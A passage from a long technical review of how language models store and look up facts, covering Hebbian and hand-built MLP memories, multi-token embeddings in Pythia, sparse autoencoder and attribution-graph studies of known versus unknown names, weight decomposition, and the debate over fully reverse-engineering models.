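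The researchers choose the outputs that separate the right value from its rivals by the widest margin, then use a random projection to compress them into far fewer dimensions. The matrix D expands the result again. The compression distorts the scores slightly, but a wide enough margin ensures that the right value still ranks first. The number of dimensions needed grows only with log V, so the whole network needs a number of weights proportional to

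K log V / ρ²

where ρ is what the researchers call the decodability of the values. It is small when some values are hard to tell apart and need a bigger network. If the values are well spread out, ρ stays above a fixed level and the construction reaches the theoretical rate.

In experiments, the constructed networks needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions, and their size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as trained networks. The researchers also kept the overall design but trained its two stages separately, which brought the network to within about a factor of four of the size of a fully trained one. They suggest that their design captures most of the structure that networks learn in training. Similar size is weak evidence for this, though, because two very different mechanisms could need about the same number of parameters.

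The decodability result is more informative about trained networks. Decodability accounted for over 97% of the variation in how large an MLP had to be, in both trained and constructed networks, so the arrangement of the answers limits both in the same way. But this would be true of any efficient store that reads its answers with dot products, so it still doesn't show that trained and constructed networks use the same mechanism.

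### Facts as a weighted sum of stored values

In 2026 part of the same group published a simpler construction. Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, begin with the classical Hebbian memory, which stores each fact as the product of its value and its key and adds all the products into one matrix. Given a query q, the memory returns

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

This is a sum of all stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. If the keys are orthogonal, only the matching fact contributes. The lookup fails when each name is the sum of its token vectors. In the earlier pattern, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, while Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan play baseball. If the four tokens have orthogonal vectors of equal length, a query for Michael Jordan has a similarity of 1 with its own key, 0 with Tim Duncan, and 0.5 with each of the other two names. Basketball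 gets a total weight of 1, and baseball also gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The construction replaces the plain similarity with one that the MLP's neurons compute:

MLP(q) = (1/F) Σᵢ v_f(i) K(kᵢ, q)

F is the number of facts, v_f(i) is the value that belongs to key kᵢ, and K is the new measure of similarity. In the simplest version, K is approximately the square of the dot product. Squaring leaves 1 and 0 unchanged but reduces 0.5 to 0.25. Basketball still gets a weight of 1, while baseball now gets only 0.5, so the memory gives the right answer. Squaring acts as the logical AND because one name that matches in both parts now outweighs two names that each match in only one.

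An MLP can compute this with random input weights. Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of its input. For any two inputs, the product of a neuron's activations averages out to the squared dot product over many neurons. The output weights are the sum, over the list of facts, of each value times the neurons' activations for its key, so the network needs no training.

This network is close to the strong form of the hash and lookup hypothesis, compressed into a single layer. The random input weights act as the hash, and the output weights store all the knowledge. Shuffling the weights of Pythia's early MLPs made them much worse at separating names that share a part, so they don't work quite this way.

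A memory of this kind fails when too many slightly similar keys add up. The paper, *MLPs are Hebbians*, separates the lead of the right value over a rival into a signal from the matching fact and cross-talk from all the others. For key and value vectors spread evenly in all directions, the smallest lead over all facts is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the dimension of the vectors and C is a constant. The 1 is the signal, and the rest is cross-talk. The lead stays positive as long as m × d, which is proportional to the number of weights, grows in proportion to F log F. This is the theoretical rate for F facts with F possible values. If the vectors are crowded together, as they are in language models, the construction needs more weights by a factor that depends on the crowding.

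The construction is "optimal" only in how fast its number of weights grows with F. A weight can hold more information if it has more digits, and with limited precision the construction needs more bits in total than the theoretical minimum, by another factor of log F. The growth rate also leaves out the constant factor. An improved version, which chooses its weights by least squares instead of at random, still needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same facts. This shortfall is similar to the factor of 9.7 in the hand-coding challenge, although the tasks differ and the first figure is a ratio of parameters while the second is a ratio of facts.

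Inside a transformer, an MLP must also recall facts from inexact keys, because attention delivers an imprecise version of each key. The researchers put one key among random junk tokens and trained a transformer with a frozen fact-storing MLP to retrieve its value. The MLP stored all the facts as soon as the smallest lead was above zero, but the transformer could use it reliably only when the lead was clearly larger. Garcia and colleagues calculate that the tolerable error is proportional to √(d / (F log F)), so storing four times as many facts at the same dimension cuts it by a little more than half. Dugan and colleagues had found a similar trade-off between how much an MLP stores and how well a transformer can use it. Inside a transformer, the improved Hebbian version needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP.

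Capacity alone isn't enough to judge a hand-coded network, because a recipe could match the trained networks' capacity with leads so small that no real transformer could use it. One reader asked Bushnaq whether the agents' solutions were as robust to noise as trained ones.

The researchers also replaced the whole MLP of a one-layer transformer with one that stored a changed list of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, this swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing success, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method. The swap hardly affected the model's predictions on other text. These replacement MLPs were trained rather than constructed, though a constructed MLP scored above 0.98 in another test. The transformer had also learned from the start to get its facts from a separate MLP. The editing works because the researchers know exactly which part holds the facts, and nobody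 knows that in enough detail for Pythia.

### What a construction proves

These networks show that a short recipe can explain how weights compactly encode a list of arbitrary facts, even though the list itself cannot be shortened. This qualifies the argument that pure memorisation leaves nothing to explain beyond the full table of inputs and outputs. In the Hebbian construction, individual neurons mean nothing in particular because their input weights are random, but we still know why the network gives the right answer, how many facts it can hold and what kind of query will make it fail.

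Pythia may not look up athletes in any of these ways. The designs in this section do the same job in different ways, which include a table in the weights, sets of silent neurons and a weighted sum of values. They also use one layer, while Pythia's lookup runs through several layers that depend on each other's output. Their designers chose which facts to store, whereas Pythia learned its facts along with everything else in its training text.

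One theorem in *MLPs are Hebbians* seems to close this gap, because it covers trained networks as well. It states that any MLP is exactly a Hebbian memory of its own outputs:

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z)

Here the xᵢ are example inputs, the yᵢ are the MLP's outputs for them, and K is a measure of similarity computed from the neurons' activations, after correcting for how those activations vary together. The equation holds for every input z and every MLP, even one with random weights that has never learned a fact, so it can't be evidence that Pythia stores facts as a Hebbian memory.

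The equation would help explain recall if the similarities behaved like a lookup, with a large value for the matching name and small ones for the rest. If Michael Jordan's output were instead a mixture of hundreds of large positive and negative contributions from unrelated people, the equation would still be true but would explain little. Researchers could calculate the similarities for Pythia's MLPs, but they would need more examples than the 1,500 athletes, because the correction requires at least as many inputs as the layer has neurons, which is about 10,000. Garcia and colleagues list how pretrained models store facts as an open question.

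Some evidence from a trained model fits the idea that neurons belong to answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two facts share only their answer. A constructed lookup can contain such neurons because it assigns neurons to labels and lets unrelated keys share them. However, this neuron is in layer 28 of 32, much later than the layers where Pythia looks up a sport, so it might be passing on an answer that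 earlier layers found.

Recent AI systems make it harder to treat building a network as a test of understanding. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small networks without gradient descent. According to *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), the model wrote game-playing networks from the rules alone, and these beat networks trained for 100 million steps. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) cautions that the report's eight experiments vary in strength, with some covering thousands of trials and others resting on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

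Working weights from an AI system can be a good starting point for an explanation, but like working weights from training, they don't provide one by themselves. In another of the MIT experiments, GPT-6 Astra spent about eight hours editing a small language model to stop it from repeating itself. Barry realized from the edit that most of the search amounted to solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Solving it directly took a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. Something similar could happen with the agents' solutions to the hand-coding challenge, if someone can reduce them to a recipe and then check whether trained networks follow it.

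Bushnaq said the goals of the research were to store, remove and find facts, and that finding them mattered most. A real MLP layer probably contains both memorised facts and more general circuits. If researchers knew what stored facts look like in the weights, they could set those weights aside and study the rest.

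## Studying what was looked up instead of how

Nanda and colleagues recommend studying what the early MLPs look up and leaving the lookup itself unexplained. By the end of layer 6, the vector at " Jordan" contains the sport in a form that later attention heads can read. Researchers can find out what else the vector contains, and which later components use it, without knowing how MLPs 2 to 6 produced it.

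### Multi-token embeddings

Researchers already treat token embeddings this way. The rows of Pythia's embedding table have structure worth studying, such as a direction for tokens that start with a space, but the lookup from " Jordan" to its row has no intermediate steps to explain.

A multi-token embedding would do for a name of several tokens what a row of the embedding matrix does for a single token. It forms on the last token of a name the model knows, and linear directions in it correspond to the person's attributes. Michael Jordan's vector, for example, has an unusually large component in the "plays basketball" direction. On this view, the early MLPs are one large lookup table, whose entries may have structure even if the weights store them in an unstructured way.

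The comparison only works because few token sequences need a row in the table. A table of all possible token pairs would have 2.5 billion rows, and each further token would multiply that by 50,000. The names of people the model knows are a far smaller set. Nanda and colleagues point out that it wouldn't be productive to describe a whole language model as a table from texts to next tokens, although it is possible.

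Multi-token embeddings also differ from contextual word embeddings, which researchers have long studied in models such as BERT. A contextual embedding represents a word in its sentence, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". A multi-token embedding combines the parts of a name and should be much the same in any sentence. The test with bare names supports this, and Google DeepMind also found that writing "Mr Michael Jordan" didn't substantially change the vector. Models probably add context to these vectors later, which blurs the distinction.

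The team thought it would lose little by not explaining how the lookup works. It expected most of the computation that matters for practical questions to happen in the middle and late layers, which take the vectors the lookup produces as input. The early vector at a name also depends little on the preceding text, so looking up facts seemed to be the only thing the early MLPs could be doing there. But the team was extrapolating from athletes when it predicted that other simple cases of recognizing something and recalling its attributes would work the same way, and it was less sure about questions that chain several facts.

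### Names that don't fit neatly

The early layers have to determine how many tokens belong together. "On Friday, the athlete Michael Jordan" ends in a two-token name, while "On her coronation, Queen Elizabeth II" ends in a three-token one. "Queen Elizabeth" is already a name, so the model may form an embedding at " Elizabeth". That embedding can't reflect the " II" that follows, so the model has to form another one at " II".

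Longer names may therefore need more layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured this in Llama 2 7B with ordinary words that have their own token. They split "table" into "ta" and "ble", for example, and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word, near the end of the model. The model handles some splits much better than others. It treats "ad" + "vanced" almost like "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word.

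To see when the pieces come together, Busigin and Pinter took the last piece's vector from a run with a split that works and inserted it into a run with a split that doesn't. For two-piece words, the vector after layer 2 recovered at least 80% of the difference between the two runs. Three-piece words needed about three more layers, but each piece after the third added less than one layer, so six-piece words needed only the vector after layer 6. The middle positions helped pass on information from the first piece. If names behave similarly, the lookup for Queen Elizabeth II should finish a few layers later than the one for Michael Jordan. The method can't test this, because it needs a single-token version of the word for comparison, and most full names don't have one.

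The same experiments support the idea that attention collects the tokens in Pythia and the MLPs combine them. "Poor" split into "po" + "or" works well, while "error" split into "err" + "or" works badly. Both words end in the same piece, so at that position the two runs can differ only in what attention brings from the first piece. For such pairs, transferring the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap on average. When the words shared their first piece, as with "folder" and "food", transferring the attention output closed only 1%, while transferring the MLP output closed 53%.

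Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP doesn't retrieve a stored entry. When they scaled its output from zero to its normal size, the match with the intact word improved smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, with no threshold. This is weak evidence, because if the layer had looked up a stored vector v, scaling its output by α would add αv to the residual stream, and the match could improve just as smoothly. A threshold inside the lookup would show up when researchers vary the layer's input, not its output.

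The last token of a name is a good place to look for its embedding, but the embedding may form earlier, as the Google DeepMind team suspected for some athletes with longer names.

The two Michael Jordans raise a different problem, because the same tokens stand for two people. If early layers ignored everything before the name, "the statistician Michael Jordan" would produce the same vector after layer 6 as "the basketball player Michael Jordan". A probe would then read "basketball" in both cases, and later layers would have to correct the mistake. The strict version of the idea implies this, but the team only guessed about such names and did not test them.

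### Do early layers mostly process nearby text?

The results on names suggested a broader claim, that the first 10% to 20% of a model's layers specialize in nearby text for all kinds of tokens. A long word may reach the model as several tokens that mean little separately, so it would make sense for the model to join them before relating them to distant text.

Google DeepMind tested this on arbitrary passages from the Pile. The team ran the model on each passage, then on only its last few tokens, and compared the residual streams at the final token. If x is the vector with the full text, x′ the vector with the shortened text and μ the average vector over all tokens, the measure was

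cos(x − μ, x′ − μ)

Without subtracting μ, any two vectors would look similar, because they share a large component. A result of 1 means that removing the earlier text didn't change the vector's direction. Squaring the result makes it easier to interpret. If a vector holds 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 suggests that about 81 of them are the same.

With five tokens left, the similarity was clearly higher in early layers than in late ones. It fell gradually until about layer 10, then roughly leveled off. But it was below 1 even in the earliest layers, and usually not near 1 even with ten tokens left, so some information from distant tokens reaches the early layers. The team called this a "soft specialisation".

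A vector might also change little in early layers because it still consists mostly of the current token's embedding. To check this, the team kept only the current token and a start marker. The similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even right after layer 0, so early layers take in a lot from the nearest tokens.

The similarity varied widely between kinds of tokens. Right after layer 0, with ten tokens left, it was extremely high for most words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "the" and "which", and lower still for punctuation. The team guessed that a comma or a "the" has a clear meaning without its neighbors, so the model can start relating it to distant text immediately. Some commas seem to summarize the sentiment of a whole clause. Names consist of words and word fragments, so the claim holds best for the tokens that matter to the athlete study.

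A reader of the post argued that the results show no specialization by distance. When only ten tokens are left, any loss of similarity must come from text further back. Most of that loss occurs in roughly the first ten layers, as does most of the loss from nearby text. On this reading, the model takes in text from all distances at once, and nearby text matters more. One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens both count as nearby, and that the claim was about early layers looking less at text 100 tokens back. The reader then asked why the post had no results for longer contexts.

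Comparing five tokens with ten can't show where the model takes in text from 100 tokens back. The gradual decline up to layer 10 also extends well beyond the first 10% to 20% of layers.

The reader also suggested measuring how far back attention heads attend. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* later reported a version of this measurement for several models, including Pythia 2.8B. The share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens is highest in early layers and then declines. This supports the team's claim, but the decline could also mean that more heads are attending to resting positions, rather than using information from distant text. The paper also notes that its stages of processing overlap and that factual recall may proceed differently.

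One of its examples is head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, which carries information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to the last one. The Google DeepMind team had found that averaging all attention from layer 2 onwards hardly affected the lookup. Both results can be right if layers 0 and 1 are enough for most names and longer words need more layers.

Stronger evidence comes from Busigin and Pinter, who looked for a direction in the vectors of isolated words that separates splits that work from splits that don't, then tested it on other words inside Wikipedia sentences. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, it separated the two groups almost as well for words in sentences (AUC 0.91) as for isolated words (0.94), but its performance on words in sentences declined steadily in deeper layers. So when the model joins the pieces, the vector at the end of the word is still similar to what it would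 be without the rest of the sentence. Busigin and Pinter found two-stage joining in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6% to 30% of layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also concluded that assembling words from their tokens is a core process in language models.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) translated each layer's vectors into predictions of the next token. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with 33% after the last layer. They attribute this partly to early layers being unable to use the facts in the middle MLPs yet. But in the smaller Pythia, the sport is readable at the end of the name by layer 6. These results are compatible because the word after "Michael Jordan" is seldom "basketball". A vector can contain a fact long before the model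 uses it to predict a word, so looking only at predictions would miss the multi-token embedding.

### Why sparse autoencoders don't explain the lookup

If researchers want to know what a multi-token embedding contains, sparse autoencoders are an obvious tool. A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector x as

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

The directions dⱼ come from a large learned dictionary, b is a constant vector, and only a few of the strengths aⱼ are above zero for any one input. Ideally each direction has a clear meaning. The Google DeepMind team expected to find directions for "first name is Michael", "surname is Jordan" and "plays basketball", and perhaps one for Michael Jordan himself if the dictionary was very large.

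The team hadn't tried this, but doubted that it would reveal the mechanism. Suppose an autoencoder finds the two name directions before an MLP layer and "plays basketball" after it. Each name direction changes the input of nearly all of the layer's 10,000 neurons, and the basketball direction receives a small contribution from nearly all of them. We would still need to explain how 10,000 GELU curves add up to the right answer. Explaining a single curve could be enough if the features lined up with individual neurons, but the experiments on Pythia had given little reason to expect that.

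Autoencoders could still have narrowed the hypotheses. If the sport had appeared as a feature only after layer 4, that would have strongly hinted at where the lookup happens. But the team didn't expect such a jump, because its probes had improved smoothly from layer to layer.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs in Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

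Each feature's score was how often it was active on the last token of known entities minus how often it was active on the last token of unknown ones. Some features separated the two groups almost perfectly, and the best ones worked for all four entity types. One responds to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". In the 2-billion-parameter model, which has 26 layers, the separation improved until about layer 9.

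These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the model, it declined to answer almost every question. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had previously declined to discuss. The changes were about twice the length of the residual stream vector, so they show more clearly what the features can do than how much they normally matter.

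Part of the effect works through attention. Ferrando and colleagues found a recall circuit in Gemma 2 similar to Pythia's. The heads that extract attributes attend more to known names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces their attention even to known names. These findings fit the suspicion that MLP 1 in Pythia helps later heads detect athletes, and they may also be related to the longer MLP outputs for known names. But they don't explain how the weights distinguish "Jordan" from "Joordan", because the features indicate only the result of that distinction and the experiments trace how the model uses it.

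*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies a similar question in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing Michael Jordan with a made-up person, Michael Batkin. When the model simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it added "pickleball". As a chat assistant, it responded with an apology for not finding a record of such a person.

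In their account, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball". When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

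The features that mark an answer as known are separate from the answer itself. The same mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

Some of the experiments didn't fit this account. Turning on the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

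### What an attribution graph leaves out

The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature influenced other features and the final answer. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, includes a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Its arrows run from the name to features for Jordan, and from those features to basketball, so the graph looks like an explanation of the lookup.

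But the arrows describe a replacement model, in which Lindsey and colleagues substituted a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. The transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs using 30 million features, few of them active at once. With so many features, some can be specific to Michael Jordan even if no neurons in the original network are. A transcoder trained on Pythia could also have such features, and its graph might then look like single-step detokenization, even though the experiments on Pythia refuted that hypothesis.

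*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises this problem in general terms. A wider replacement can represent computations that the original network cannot, so it may learn a different internal structure. The researchers can check a graph by changing features in the original model, and many of these checks succeeded for Jordan and Batkin. A successful check confirms that a direction affects the answer, but not that the original weights compute it the way the transcoder does.

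Features for Jordan also don't always carry over to other names. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model put 72.8% of its probability on "basketball" for Michael Jordan and guessed golf for Michael Batkin. Inserting features specific to Jordan at twice their normal strength made basketball the top answer for Batkin too, but raised its probability only from 3.4% to 12.5%. So these features push the model towards basketball, but much of its confidence about Jordan must come from something else. The figures for Batkin are only illustrative because they come from a single made-up name.

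### Taking the weights apart

Explaining the lookup itself requires a method that works on the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, few of which are needed for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that estimates which components matter most for an input, runs the network with only those, and trains the components to reproduce the network's original output. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including features in superposition.

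*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about a fortieth of Pythia 2.8B. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

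For each input, a second network estimates which terms are necessary. The output must then stay the same when an adversary weakens or removes any combination of the others. This rules out a trivial solution that has a separate term for every training example and switches on the right one each time, which would reproduce all the outputs without explaining anything. The adversary can leave several of these terms on at once, and they would interfere with one another.

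This form suits some kinds of memory well, such as the Hebbian construction, in which each fact adds one term of exactly the form uvᵀ to the output weights. If Pythia stored athletes this way, a perfect decomposition could in principle isolate the term for Michael Jordan, and researchers could read or delete it.

But the adversary could prevent this. Suppose the term for Jordan gives basketball a lead of 1, and 1,000 terms for other people each raise or lower that lead by 0.01 at random. Together they usually change it by only about 0.3. But an adversary that removes only the 500 or so terms that raise the lead lowers it by 5, which makes the answer wrong. The decomposition would then fail the test even though it had correctly identified every fact. The paper describes this problem for a theoretical toy case and has no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require. Facts in superposition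 seem especially likely to cause this problem.

In practice, the decomposition was moderately robust to a weak adversary, but removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary terms still changed the output drastically. The detailed case studies cover pronouns and closing brackets, which follow rules, and not the recall of facts. The researchers also concede that their own attribution graphs trace influence between the components but can't be run to compute the answer. They have only begun to study the hard part of the athlete problem, which is how contributions combine at the neurons' curves. Their early results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

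### Living with an unexplained lookup

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the overview that memorisation is a major reason for pessimism about fully explaining networks. Chan's example was canary strings, unique sequences of characters that people put into documents to detect whether a model has trained on those documents. Some models can reproduce these strings, which have no pattern for an explanation to use. Chan thought a very large autoencoder might find a feature for Michael Jordan, who comes up in many texts, but couldn't see how it would help with a canary string.

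Chan hoped that no interesting reasoning would depend largely on uninterpretable memorization. Researchers might never learn how a model stores its facts, or even what all the facts are, but could still recognize the circuits that use them. Chan compared this to AlphaGo, saying that people can mostly explain its play by its search procedure and training, even without understanding its neural networks.

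Knowing what a model looks up, but not how, is enough for some questions. A researcher studying how a model combines two facts about Jordan can take both as given, but one checking whether it has memorised something dangerous needs to know what is in the lookup table. Nanda and colleagues concede that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that researchers have found all the facts the MLPs supply. They suggest checking how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for.

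That check works well for common facts but poorly for rare ones. Suppose a fact matters for one token in a million, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.000005, far too little to notice. A list of facts could therefore explain nearly all of a model's performance and still omit the one an investigator is looking for.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

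In 2023 Nanda and colleagues called their failure meaningful evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model. They didn't rule out that goal, and said they would be very excited to see progress on the lookup. They still expected interpretability to be useful if researchers explained the crucial parts of a model and left many others as black boxes.

In a later review, Nanda still endorsed the project's original idea, but he had mostly come to think of this kind of problem as "cursed" and favored other approaches, such as transcoders. He considered this a fairly useful conclusion, though he based it partly on other evidence. He also thought the project had taken much longer than it should have.

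He has since moved further from the original ambition. In an interview with 80,000 Hours on the race to read AI minds, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want from interpretability. But he thought the field had already produced things useful for safety. He said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

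In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda announced that his whole team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. Google DeepMind recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited work at Anthropic on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes when it is being tested. In that work, adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

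Other researchers still pursue the original goal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, whose core contributors mostly work at the interpretability company Goodfire, aims to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole behaviors, and eventually of an entire model. It argues that people need to understand networks in terms of their weights before they can design ones with more of the qualities they want. Its method can also be used to edit the weights, although the one edit it demonstrates only changes how a small model predicts emoticons.

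The athlete study supports Nanda's judgment about the tools of 2023, which were probes, ablations and the inspection of single neurons. It is weaker evidence about weight decomposition, which didn't exist in this form then. The five MLPs of the effective model have about four times as many weights as the whole model that the Goodfire team decomposed. The team suggests that decomposing a model for only a subset of its data might take much less compute, and a list of athletes' names would be such a subset.
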